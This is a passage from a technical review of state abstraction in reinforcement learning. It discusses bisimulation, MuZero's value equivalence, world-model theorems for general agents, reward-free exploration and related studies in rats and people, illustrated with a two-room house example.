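Most of the gain over reconstruction remains without the rival network, so it seems to come mainly from not having to reconstruct the image. But the result varies between tasks. On a walking task, the version with reconstruction scored 639 and the full version scored 574.

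VIBES had its largest advantage on a task in which a two-jointed arm has to touch a target that appears in a random place. It scored 930, while the best earlier method scored 598. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods concentrate on what the agent can influence, and the arm can't move the target. But the reward depends on the target's position, so an encoder that has to predict rewards must keep that information.

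They also looked at which images the encoder treats as similar. In two tasks with a robot arm, the background in each episode was one of 88 indoor scenes. For every image, they found the five images from other episodes with the closest representations and counted how many had the same background. If the encoder ignored the background completely, about 1.1% of these images would have the same one.

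| Task | VIBES | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube | 8.0% | 40.9% |
| Turning a tap | 5.6% | 41.0% |

VIBES has therefore dropped most, but not all, of the background. DreamerV3 sorts images largely by scene, yet it did at least as well on the tasks, scoring 607 and 851 to VIBES's 562 and 757. Neither difference was statistically significant, and DreamerV3 had about three times as many trainable parameters. With enough capacity, an agent can keep irrelevant distinctions and still act well, just as the lamp resident can keep track of the radio.

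The target-reaching task provided a more telling example. Some of the images that VIBES treated as close neighbours showed the arm and the target rotated together around the arm's base. Rotating both doesn't change which joint movements bring the arm to the target, so the two situations are bisimilar without any renaming of actions. Unlike a video, the arm's absolute direction is under the agent's control, and another agent rewarded for pointing the arm north would need it. So the encoder seems to have dropped the direction because it is irrelevant to this particular goal. The evidence is slight because it comes from inspecting the neighbours of 20 selected images, and Freed and colleagues did not train a second agent with a different reward for comparison.

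They warn that an agent whose reward changes has to relearn its representation, because it may have thrown away what the new task needs. They contrast such an agent with very large models like DreamerV4, which learn from video without a particular task and need far more data and parameters.

### Agents trained only to earn reward

SAC trains its encoder only to help the agent earn reward, not to ignore anything. The agent often earns substantial reward despite the noise, but this doesn't show that its encoder has discarded the noise, because the later parts of the network that choose actions could be doing so instead. The denoising factor measures the encoder directly, but Luo and colleagues caution against using it to compare agents that behave differently. An agent that keeps returning to similar situations under different noise can get a much higher factor without having a better encoder.

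There is at least a theoretical reason for an agent with limited experience to ignore details. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, use the children's game in which a player looks for a hidden object and hears only "warm" or "cold". In their version, the player moves on an endless grid without seeing its position and learns after each step whether it has moved closer to the goal. It trains within three steps of the goal and then has to find it from much further away.

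A player that treats every history of moves and answers as a separate situation doesn't know what to do in the second stage, because it has never seen histories that long. But to reach the goal in nearly the shortest time, it only has to work out which of eight directions to move in. A player that reduces its history to these eight cases has already experienced all of them by the end of the training stage. Mustakim and Lehnert derive a limit on how much reward an agent can lose in new tasks, and use it to show how fewer abstract states can improve performance there. This explains why a small representation would help an agent, but not whether ordinary training would produce one.

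MuZero, a program developed at DeepMind, is a useful test case because it learns a model without trying to reproduce its observations. It matched the best earlier programs at Go, chess and shogi, and it also plays Atari video games. It trains its model to predict rewards, the values of positions and its own choices of action. The training doesn't require the model to keep or discard any other information. The aim is *value equivalence*, which means the model should give the right values even if it gets other things wrong.

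In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for a series of actions with the rewards those actions actually brought.

The predictions were highly accurate for the next few steps as long as the agent followed its usual policy. The errors grew steadily over longer stretches of up to ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. He and colleagues conclude that the models are not fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced their training data.

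They also evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two tasks, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the error in its predicted value. In another test, they used the model from one point in an agent's training to evaluate the policy from a different point. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models gave very inaccurate values for the better policies that the same agent learned later.

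This limits what the agent can discover by planning. MuZero normally uses its learned policy to decide which actions to consider. When He and colleagues removed this guidance, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, though planning with the true rules did not. With the guidance, planning improved somewhat on the learned policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. The guidance appears to help partly by keeping the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

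MuZero may be in the same position as the lamp resident that always moves, whose two blocks were enough to predict its own rewards but not to find a better policy. A simpler explanation is that MuZero has little experience of the actions it rarely takes, and any model, including one trained to predict whole images, is likely to be poor where it has little data. He and colleagues did not compare MuZero with a model trained to predict images, and suggest this as future work. Errors in predicted reward also don't show what else the representation contains. A model of Breakout could record the colour of every brick and still mispredict the reward from an unfamiliar sequence of moves. The study therefore shows that MuZero's model falls short of what its goal requires, but not whether the model also keeps things that the goal does not require.

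Researchers can test what information a network keeps by using a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a particular fact from the network's internal activity. *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, a 2024 study by Zichao Li, Yanshuai Cao and Jackie Cheung, applied probes to large language models that were given descriptions of objects in containers and had to plan how to rearrange the objects. The probes tested for different levels of abstraction, from a full description of the scene to only the information needed to choose the next action. Further training on the task strengthened the models' tendency to keep the information needed for the next action at the expense of the full description.

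This is closer to the evidence we need, since the training rewarded good plans and did not require the models to forget the rest of the scene. But when a probe fails to find a fact, the network may still store it in a form the probe can't read. A model with limited capacity might also represent the most useful facts most clearly without treating any two situations as exactly the same.

### Rats and people

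Experimenters can set a program's reward, but they have to infer an animal's. In *States as goal-directed concepts*, Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023) inferred it for rats in an existing experiment on choice. A rat smelled an odour and then poked its nose into one of two wells to get sugar water. One odour meant that only the left well would give sugar water, another that only the right well would, and a third that the rat could choose either. In each block of trials, one well gave more sugar water than the other or gave it sooner. The rat received no signal when this changed.

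Amir and colleagues gave each sequence of trials a score:

$$g = \beta_1(\text{large} - \text{small}) + \beta_2(\text{short} - \text{long}) + \beta_3(\text{right} - \text{left})$$

The words in brackets stand for the numbers of large and small amounts, short and long waits, and pokes to the right and left. For each rat, they looked for the weights β₁, β₂ and β₃, with squares summing to 1, that gave its actual behaviour the highest average score per trial. They took these weights to describe the rat's goal. For comparison, they simulated rats that met the same odours and wells but chose at random.

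The weights for large amounts and short waits were significantly higher for the real rats than for the simulated ones, but the weights for choosing right over left were not. The real rats also scored significantly higher on average than the simulated rats when the scores were calculated with the fitted weights, but not when they were calculated with random weights.

We would expect thirsty rats to prefer more sugar water sooner, so the more interesting claim is about how they represent their situation. Amir and colleagues propose that an agent's states are groups of experiences it finds equally desirable. Suppose a rat's weights are 0.6 for amount, 0.8 for waiting time and 0 for side. A sequence with four more large amounts than small ones, and equal numbers of everything else, scores 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. One with three more short waits than long ones scores 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. On this account, if the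 two sequences have the same number of trials, the rat is in the same state after either.

But the experiment does not test whether the rat treats these two histories alike, because it includes no measurements of brain activity and no choice that would reveal a difference. Because the score is a weighted sum, the best weights are proportional to the average differences in the rat's own record. A rat that had on average 0.3 more large amounts than small ones per trial, 0.4 more short waits than long ones and no preference for either side would get exactly the weights 0.6, 0.8 and 0. The weights therefore summarise what the rat obtained, and a rat that returned to the better well out of habit would get the same ones. Limited memory could also produce behaviour that looks like grouping, since a rat that remembers only its last few trials can't distinguish most long histories, whatever its goal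 is.

Experimenters can give people a goal and then ask what they noticed. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (*Nature*, 2022), Mark Ho and colleagues had participants plan routes through mazes with several obstacles and then report how aware they had been of each one. Participants tended to be more aware of the obstacles that mattered for planning a good route, although all of the obstacles were in plain sight.

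Nobody had told the participants to ignore anything, so this is evidence of the second kind. But it does not show that the goal was enough to cause the simplification. In Ho and colleagues' explanation, people balance how useful a simplified maze is for planning against how complicated it is to think about. If complexity didn't matter, they would have no reason to leave any obstacle out. It is also hard to tell from reports of awareness whether people left an obstacle out or just paid less attention to it. A participant might have stored the whole maze and then looked mainly at the parts near the route.

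Brain scans offer a measure that doesn't depend on such reports. In *Goal-seeking compresses neural codes for space in the human hippocampus and orbitofrontal cortex* (2023), Paul Muhle-Karbe and colleagues scanned people as they steered a figure through four connected rooms to two goals, one after the other. A cue told them how one goal's location depended on the other's. Activity patterns for places that served as goals became more alike in the two brain areas named in the title, and people who showed a stronger effect learned the task better.

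We would expect the patterns to become more similar if the brain were starting to treat the two places as one. Muhle-Karbe and colleagues instead explain the similarity by proposing that the brain represents a person's current location and their destination at the same time. Someone standing at one goal and thinking of the next would then produce a mixture of the two patterns, even if they never confused the places or treated them as interchangeable.

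## What must an agent distinguish when it has many goals?

An agent can avoid relearning its abstraction for each new goal if the abstraction keeps every distinction that any of its possible goals requires. In the two-room house, the lamp resident needs to know the room and the lamp, and the radio resident needs to know the room and the radio. A partition that serves both must separate all eight states, so no coarser partition can serve all five residents.

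### A reward for every state

Under the strictest standard, states can be merged only if they give the same reward. If an agent's goal can be any reward that depends on its current state, then in any MDP, a partition that works for every goal must put each state in its own block. This is because, for any state g, the agent could receive 1 in g and 0 everywhere else, so g cannot be merged with any other state.

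Most of the looser criteria don't help. Starting from any other state t, the agent earns nothing until it reaches g, which takes at least one step, so

$$V^*(t) \le \gamma\, V^*(g) < V^*(g)$$

The second inequality holds because g is worth at least 1. Any criterion that preserves optimal values therefore separates g from every other state. Only the loosest criterion, which preserves just the best action, may still allow mergers.

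How the goals differ matters more than how many there are. An agent needs no more blocks of states for a hundred goals than for one of them if the goals differ only in how much a lit lamp is worth.

### One-off decisions

Economists studied a simpler version of this problem, in which a person makes one decision and receives a payoff that depends on the state of the world. In "The Payoff-Relevant Description of States and Acts" (1963), Jacob Marschak proposed describing the world only as finely as the payoffs require. Two states count as the same if every available act has the same payoff in both. A shopkeeper can then ignore the wind when deciding whether to stock umbrellas, and may be able to ignore the rain when deciding whether to stock kites.

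In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved that one source of information is at least as useful as another to everyone, whatever their payoffs, exactly when the second is equivalent to the first with noise added. If each source shows which block of a partition the world is in, this means the first partition is finer than the second. When neither is finer, some people do better with the first source and others with the second. For example, one of the shopkeepers will do better with a weather report that gives only the rain, and another with a report that gives only the wind.

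Blackwell's result also gives the limiting case for one-off decisions. Any partition coarser than the full set of states merges at least two states, and someone whose payoff depends on telling those two apart would do worse using that partition.

Descriptions are easy to combine here. If one shopkeeper needs to know about rain and the other about wind, a report of both is enough for each of them, and for a third whose payoff depends on any combination of the two.

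### When combining partitions is not enough

This can fail when states matter because of what they lead to. Suppose an environment has two states, A and B, and four outcomes, each with two coordinates that are 0 or 1. The agent goes from A to (0,0) or (1,1), and from B to (0,1) or (1,0), with equal probability in each case. It then stays there forever. Its actions have no effect, and it receives no reward in A or B.

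An agent that cares only about the first coordinate can merge A and B, because both lead to a first coordinate of 1 half the time. An agent that cares only about the second coordinate can merge them for the same reason. The common refinement of the two agents' partitions separates the four outcomes but still merges A and B.

An agent that wants both coordinates to be 1 must not merge states A and B, because it can reach this goal from A but never from B. The table gives the values for a discount factor of 0.9.

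| Reward on each step in an outcome | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| The first coordinate | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| The second coordinate | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| The sum of the coordinates | 9 | 9 |
| 1 if both coordinates are 1, otherwise 0 | 4.5 | 0 |

The third agent still values A and B correctly after merging them, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. But it can no longer predict its rewards, since A gives a reward of 0 or 2 on each step, while B always gives 1. The fourth agent's reward is the product of the coordinates, so its average depends on how the two coordinates vary together, which neither of the first two agents had any reason to keep track of.

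This problem arises only in stochastic environments. In a deterministic environment, if two states share a block in each of two homogeneous partitions, any given action takes them to states that also share a block in each. The common refinement is therefore homogeneous too, which is why combining the residents' partitions works in the house.

The general solution is to group states that have the same reward for every goal, then refine that partition with Dean and Givan's algorithm. In the example, the algorithm starts with A, B and (0,0) in one block and ends with all six states separate. The final partition works for the original goals and for any other reward that depends only on their rewards, such as their sum or product.

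### How goals narrow down a model

A partition limits what an agent can tell apart, but an agent can also see every state and have an inaccurate model of how they change. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe exactly how much inaccuracy a given use of the model allows. They consider the update that planning algorithms use to evaluate a policy π:

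$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big]$$

Here v is any function that assigns a number to each state, such as a current estimate of the state's value. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same result for every policy and function in those sets. MuZero is designed to achieve value equivalence.

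Each additional policy or function can rule out models but can never readmit one, so the set of adequate models shrinks as the agent's uses for its model grow. To measure how fast, Grimm and colleagues assume that the rewards are known and count the dimensions of the set, which is roughly the number of transition probabilities that the agent could still choose freely. With no restrictions there are (|S| − 1)|S||A| dimensions, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions, because the last probability in each distribution follows from the others. With m policies and k functions, the dimension is at most

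$$|S|\,\big(|S||A| - mk\big)$$

The functions must be linearly independent, so none is a weighted sum of the others. The policies must meet a similar condition in each state, so m cannot exceed the number of actions. In the house, "always move" and "always press" are enough for m = 2, since every other policy is a mixture of these two in each state.

The house has 7 × 8 × 2 = 112 unrestricted dimensions. The bound is 8 × (16 − 2k), which falls to 64 for k = 4 and to 0 for k = 8. The last column below gives the exact number for functions that depend only on certain facts.

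| What the functions may depend on | k | Bound | Actual dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the same number in every state) | 1 | 112 | 112 |
| The room | 2 | 96 | 48 |
| The room and the lamp | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| The room, the lamp and the radio | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The first row rules out nothing because every model's probabilities add up to 1. The actual dimensions in the middle rows are lower than the bound because the house is deterministic. For example, a model for the lamp resident has to put all the probability on the right combination of room and lamp. This leaves only one number free for each of the 16 combinations of state and action, the chance that the radio is on.

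The example with two coordinates shows how a wrong model can still give correct updates for several goals. Suppose that in the model, A leads to (0,1) or (1,0). The model gives the right update for each coordinate, and hence for any weighted sum of the two. Adding their product to the set of functions rules the model out, because the true average of the product after A is one half, while the average in the model is 0.

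Grimm and colleagues present a model's freedom to be wrong about some transitions as an advantage. They compared models trained for value equivalence with models trained to predict transitions as accurately as possible, limiting the capacity of both. The models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies, especially when capacity was tightly limited. An agent with more goals has less of this freedom, and when k = |S| and m = |A|, its model must match the true dynamics exactly.

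Adding policies without adding goals may never narrow the possible models to one. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires a model only to give the correct final value of each policy for one reward, not correct updates for arbitrary functions. Even if the model must do this for every possible policy, many different models may qualify, and each of them yields an optimal policy. In the extreme case of the indifferent resident, every policy is worth 0 in every model, so all 112 dimensions remain unconstrained.

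Correct values for the eight single-state rewards close them all. Take the policy of always moving, and write its values in a table M, with a row for each starting state and a column for each rewarded state. If P is the table of transition probabilities under Move, and I is the table with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, then

$$M = I + \gamma P + \gamma^2 P^2 + \cdots = (I - \gamma P)^{-1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P = \frac{I - M^{-1}}{\gamma}$$

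Anyone who knows these values can therefore calculate exactly what Move does in every state. The same calculation with the policy of always pressing gives the effects of Press.

### Choosing well without knowing the values

However, an agent may only need to choose good actions, and for that it needs to distinguish far fewer states. Suppose a resident of the house can have any of the eight single-state rewards and knows which one it has. In the kitchen, it can press if the lamp is not in the position its goal requires, and move otherwise. In the bedroom, it can do the same with the radio.

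The rule always takes the shortest route. From K01 with K00 as the goal, the resident moves, presses and moves back. Once it has reached the goal, it can't stay there, because both actions change the state, but it returns every second step, which is as often as possible. It never needs to know the position of the appliance in the other room, because it will see this when it gets there. So four blocks are enough to act optimally for all eight goals, although preserving the values takes eight blocks.

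*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in one sense, an agent cannot handle many goals with a collection of simple rules and no model of its environment when the goals have enough steps. Rodney Brooks had argued for something close to such an agent in robotics in 1991, when he proposed that the world is its own best model.

### Recovering the dynamics from an agent's choices

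The environment is an MDP without a reward. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state and receives a goal, which is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order. Each sub-goal names some states or actions and requires the agent to reach those states or take those actions now, on the next step or eventually. A goal can also contain two alternative lists, and completing either one is enough. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest list.

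The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe which actions such an agent chooses for different goals can estimate every transition probability p with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

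The proof uses goals that offer the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose the kitchen switch sticks, so that pressing it in K00 turns the lamp on with probability 0.9, and an observer wants to find out this number. The observer gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- press on the first step, and then, in ten later tries of the switch from K00, have the lamp come on at most k times;
- move on the first step, and then, in ten such tries, have the lamp come on more than k times.

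The agent has no time limit and can always return to K00, so its chance of success depends only on the switch and on which bet it takes. Its first action shows which bet it is taking. The observer repeats the question for different values of k.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | Move |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | Move |
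| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Press |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | Press |

An optimal agent changes its choice at k = 9, and 9 successes in 10 tries gives an estimate of 0.9. A less reliable agent may give the same answer. Taking the worse bet at k = 9 would give it only 54% of the best chance of success, so any agent with a failure rate below 46% has to press.

More tries give a more precise estimate. A goal with 100 tries has a depth of 201, because each try adds two sub-goals and the first action adds one. For p = 0.9 and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.032 at that depth and at most 0.01 at a depth of 2,001. The observer would need an error below 0.005, which requires a depth of about 8,000, to tell a switch that works 90% of the time from one that works 91% of the time.

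The bound is less informative about rare events. For p = 0.001, with a depth of 201 and the same failure rate, the error can be as large as 0.0033, more than three times p. An agent can therefore meet the conditions without having learned that such an event is possible. The bound is zero if a transition is certain or impossible, so the observer could recover the dynamics of the original house exactly.

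The depth of the goals is essential. Richens and colleagues also consider *myopic* agents, which have to reach their goal on the next step, and prove that we can infer nothing definite about any transition probability from the choices of even an optimal myopic agent. Whatever the agent chooses would be optimal in an environment where all actions have the same effects, and in such an environment p could be anything. A myopic agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely.

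They tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents first learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The table shows the average error of the recovered probabilities.

| Greatest depth of the goals | After 500 steps | After 5,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
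| 600 | 0.155 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

The errors fell with experience even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, so the procedure can work when the theorem's conditions don't hold. Increasing goal depth beyond 50 made little difference, probably because the remaining errors were mostly the agents' own. But every agent had learned an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment shows only that an observer can extract a model that is already there. The claim that an agent trained without an explicit model would acquire one is supported only by the theorem.

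### Agents that act at random or cannot see the state

The original proof assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. An agent that chose between the two bets by tossing a coin would reveal nothing about p, yet it would have at least half the best chance of success. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that if the failure rate is below one half, the agent has to favour the better bet whenever the difference between the two is large enough, so the observer can again estimate p. The guarantee is weaker, however. For the switch with 100 tries and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.054 instead of 0.032.

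Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals suffice. A bet on "at most k successes" covers a huge number of sequences, each of which counts as a separate alternative. The new proof needs only two alternatives, such as "the switch fails once" and "the switch works s times in a row". With p = 0.9, the first has a probability of 0.1. The second has a probability of 0.109 for s = 21 and 0.098 for s = 22, so an optimal agent changes its choice between these two values. From that change alone, we can infer that p is between 0.897 and 0.901. In general, the error shrinks in proportion to log n/n, faster than in the original theorem.

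The result extends to agents that cannot see which state they are in. Even if all states look the same, the observer can still recover the transition probabilities. The agent doesn't need to find its way to K00, because acting at random will take it there eventually. It only has to judge which bet is better before it starts, and it may achieve its goal without knowing that it has.

The theorem concerns distinctions in how an agent's choices depend on its goals, not distinctions between the situations it is in. An agent that can't tell whether it is in K00 or K01 may still have to know that pressing the switch works more often in one than in the other. Similarly, when the resident with the four-block rule is in the kitchen, it doesn't know where the radio is set, but its rule works only because it fits what the bedroom switch does.

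### A model as fine as the goals

Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent cannot be trained without learning a world model. They add that the theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains the model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The conclusion also depends on what "general" means, because the theorem requires the agent to be competent at goals that can refer to any state. The bets about the kitchen switch, for example, refer to K00, which specifies the position of the radio.

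If the goals could mention only the room and the lamp, the best chance of achieving any of them would depend only on the lamp resident's four blocks, because those blocks form a homogeneous partition. An agent could then be optimal for all these goals, however deep, without its choices depending on the radio or on how the radio changes. An observer could recover only the dynamics of the four blocks from the agent's choices.

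Even if every possible goal concerned only the lamp, the agent would still have to take account of the room, as the lamp resident does. So its model must capture every distinction that a goal could involve, and whatever those distinctions depend on. Bisimulation gives the same answer for an agent with one reward, except that the relevant distinctions are differences in reward.

Cifuentes also argues that if an agent's goals mention only what it observes, and every state looks the same to it, then its optimal choices don't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover the probabilities from those choices. It is an open question which parts of the dynamics an observer could recover in less extreme cases.

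The theorem therefore doesn't imply that an agent with many goals must model every detail of its environment. A household robot could be very versatile without modelling how dust settles on the skirting boards, if none of its possible goals depends on that.

### Goals from a limited range

Many agents face a range of related tasks, some more common than others. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh and colleagues propose that an agent solve a sample of these tasks and list every fact that was relevant to at least one of them. It can then ignore all other facts on a new task.

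This works well if the sample covers everything that later tasks will need. Suppose 90% of a resident's tasks concern the lamp and 10% concern the radio. A sample of ten tasks has a 35% chance of including no radio task, and the resident would then drop the radio from its description. It would need 44 tasks to bring that chance below 1%. Even a complete sample can be misleading if later goals combine earlier ones. In the example with two coordinates, an agent that had encountered both original goals would still have no reason to separate A from B.

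David Abel, Dilip Arumugam, Lucas Lehnert and Michael Littman accept a small risk of such failures in *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They start with an ordinary criterion, such as equal optimal action values, and merge two states if they meet it with probability at least 1 − δ on a randomly drawn task. This δ is not the failure rate in the world-model theorem. They prove that an agent can, with high probability, learn such an abstraction from a finite sample of tasks.

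If 95% of the resident's tasks concern the lamp and δ is 0.05, the resident may merge K00 with K01 and use the lamp resident's four blocks. In the remaining 5% of tasks, it then can't tell whether the radio is on. Whether that is acceptable depends on how important those tasks are, and even a rare task, such as checking that the gas is off, can be important.

This threshold causes the same difficulty as a tolerance for differences between states. If A agrees with B in 95% of tasks, and B agrees with C in 95%, then A and C may agree in only 90%, which is too few to merge all three.

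An agent that knows nothing about its future goals can explore first, without any reward, and collect enough data to find a nearly optimal policy for whatever reward it later receives. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy, Simchowitz and Yu, 2020) shows that, for a given accuracy and episode length, the experience this takes grows in proportion to |S|²|A|, apart from logarithmic factors, where |S| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions. It also shows that no method can avoid the |S|² in the worst case. With a single known reward, the corresponding figure is |S||A|.

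The extra factor of |S| arises because an agent that must be ready for every function of the next state has to estimate the whole distribution over next states for each combination of state and action. This can take about |S| times as many trials as estimating the average of one fixed function. In an environment with 100 states, not knowing the goal in advance can therefore require about 100 times as much experience.

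An agent can need less exploration if its possible goals are limited. Suppose it knows a homogeneous partition of the 100 states into 20 blocks, and knows that any future reward will be the same throughout each block. It can then explore the reduced MDP, which has 20 states. The worst-case exploration requirement grows with the square of the number of states, so it falls by a factor of 100²/20² = 25.

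## Can an abstraction serve every goal?

An agent that might be rewarded for being in any particular state has to tell every state apart. If its reward instead depends only on the states it reaches from the next step on, the agent can safely treat some states as the same for every possible reward. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this convention for agents that learn before they know their task.

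### Differences that the environment forgets

Suppose that two states s and t have the same transition probabilities for every action. Write r(x) for the reward for arriving in state x, and V(x) for the value of continuing from there. The action value in s is

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_x P(x \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(x) + \gamma V(x)\,\big]$$

This formula depends on the current state only through its transition probabilities, so Q(s, a) = Q(t, a) for every action, regardless of the reward and discount factor. If the agent also receives a reward for its current state, the two action values differ only by the difference in that reward.

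For example, adding a display that shows a new random digit at every step gives the two-room house 80 states, but the ten states that share a room, lamp and radio setting all have the same transition probabilities. Even a resident rewarded for sevens doesn't need the current digit to plan. If it receives 1 on each step that begins with a seven, and γ = 0.9, the value of a state is 1.9 when the display shows a seven and 0.9 when it doesn't. The difference of 1 is the current reward, so eight blocks are enough for goals about later states.

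The agent does have to count each reward when it enters a state. Suppose a hall has two doors, and the state records which one the agent has just used. If nothing later depends on the door, the two states have identical transitions. An agent that receives a reward of 1 for using the left door can merge the two states once it is inside, but its model must attach the reward to the step through the door. If the model instead gives the merged state "in the hall" an average reward of one half, both doors look equally good.

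The original house allows no such mergers. Pressing the same switch twice, or moving twice, restores the starting state, so two different states never lead to the same state under the same action.

Identical transitions are also necessary. Suppose s and t differ in their probability of reaching some state x under action a. A reward of 1 for arriving in x then gives them different expected rewards, so the strictest standard separates them. Later values might seem able to cancel this difference under a looser standard, but we can choose a reward that prevents it. Let u be 1 in state x and 0 elsewhere, and set

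$$r(y) = u(y) - \gamma \max_b \sum_{z} P(z \mid y,b)\,u(z)$$

With this reward, r(y) + γV\*(y) equals u(y) in every state, so Q\*(s, a) is the probability of reaching x. Grouping states with identical transitions therefore gives the coarsest partition that preserves optimal action values for every reward on later states.

If the transitions are only nearly identical, the loss has a limit that holds for every goal. Suppose the display keeps its old digit 1% of the time and otherwise draws a new one. Changing the current digit then shifts 0.01 of probability from one next state to another. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, this shift changes the expected return from later states by at most 0.1, out of a possible 10, whatever the goal. For the resident that likes sevens, the change is about 0.01.

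An agent that cannot see the full state can instead group its histories of observations and actions. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2019) puts two histories in the same group if they give the same predictions about the future. These groups are called *causal states*, and no coarser grouping predicts as well. Zhang and colleagues approximate them by training a network to predict the next observation, and they assume that rewards depend on observations and actions. If the lamp were in a cupboard that the resident could never see into, histories that left it on could share a causal state with histories that left it off, and a resident that wanted the lamp on could not tell them apart.

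### Grouping by past and future

Misra, Henaff and colleagues (2019), in *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that sees images or other detailed observations. Each observation comes from one of a small number of hidden states, and no two hidden states can produce the same observation. They define two relations between observations:

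- *Forward* kinematic inseparability means having the same transition probabilities for every action, which is the condition above.
- *Backward* kinematic inseparability means giving the same information about the previous observation and action. The agent then reaches the two observations in a fixed ratio, wherever it comes from and whatever it does.

Observations that meet both conditions are *kinematically inseparable*. The ten digits on the random display meet both, since they have the same future and are always equally likely to appear. The two ways into the hall meet only the forward condition, because the resident chooses which door to use.

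The backward condition helps with exploration. If the agent reaches several observations in a fixed ratio whatever policy it follows, a policy that makes one of them as likely as possible also makes the others as likely as possible, so the agent needs only one policy per group. The HOMER algorithm finds these groups by training a classifier to tell real transitions from false ones. HOMER makes each false transition by pairing the observation and action from one real transition with the outcome of another. The classifier can use only a limited number of groups, so it has to merge observations when telling them apart doesn't help it classify transitions. HOMER then learns to reach each group and repeats the process for the next time step.

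Misra and colleagues prove that for every hidden state, one of HOMER's policies reaches it with at least half the highest possible probability. HOMER can then find a near-optimal policy for any given reward. The amount of experience it needs does not depend directly on the number of possible observations. In a test where random actions would find the best reward with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, HOMER consistently found a near-optimal policy and made one grouping error across 100 time steps.

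This guarantee covers every reward, but it depends on HOMER's final policy taking the whole observation as input, not just the group. Suppose a resident earns a point for pressing the switch when the display shows a seven and loses a point for pressing it at any other time. An agent that sees only the group can't do well, because the group omits the digit. HOMER can do well if its policies are flexible enough to use the digit.

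The groups are sufficient if the details they merge change every action's immediate reward by the same amount. A resident that likes sevens can assign every group an average reward of 0.1, because it sees each digit equally often whatever it does. In the original house, however, kinematic inseparability merges nothing. It removes noise from observations but keeps all the hidden states that observations can reveal.

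### Making the past irrelevant

Another approach asks for blocks that make the agent's history unnecessary. Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider the probability of each original state given the current block. They call an abstraction *Markov* if learning about earlier blocks and actions never changes these probabilities, for any policy that sees only the blocks. Their two sufficient conditions concern the following quantities:

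1. **The action taken.** The blocks before and after a step must tell us as much about the action as the full states do.
2. **The next state.** Learning the previous block must change the probability of the next state by the same factor as the probability of the next block.

Neither condition involves reward, so an abstraction can meet both and still be useless for some goals. Suppose all eight states of the house are equally likely at the start, and the resident sees only which room it is in. Moving always changes the room and pressing never does, so the resident can infer each action from the rooms before and after it. The resident learns nothing about the lamp or the radio from the history of rooms and actions, so each remains equally likely to be on or off. Both conditions hold, so the division into kitchen and bedroom is a Markov abstraction.

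This abstraction has a well-behaved reward function only because it averages out everything the lamp resident cares about. A lamp resident that used it would expect a reward of one half on every step, whatever it did, and with γ = 0.9 would value every policy at 5. That is correct on average for a resident that sees only the room, but one that could see the lamp would earn between 8.1 and 10.

Allen and colleagues' training method requires more than their definition does. It trains one network to infer the action from two successive representations, and another to tell successive pairs of observations from shuffled pairs. In the house, the lamp and radio would help the second network, because a pair in which both have changed can't be successive. Training therefore favors a representation that includes the lamp and radio, but it doesn't favor including the random digit.

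They tested it on a six-by-six grid that the agent saw as noisy images. After training without reward, the agent learned to navigate as well as one that received its exact position. A version trained only to infer actions did equally well on this grid, although they show that this training is not enough in general. In robot control tasks, where training also used rewards, adding their method to an existing algorithm sped up learning on four tasks and slowed it on one.

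### Keeping what the agent can influence

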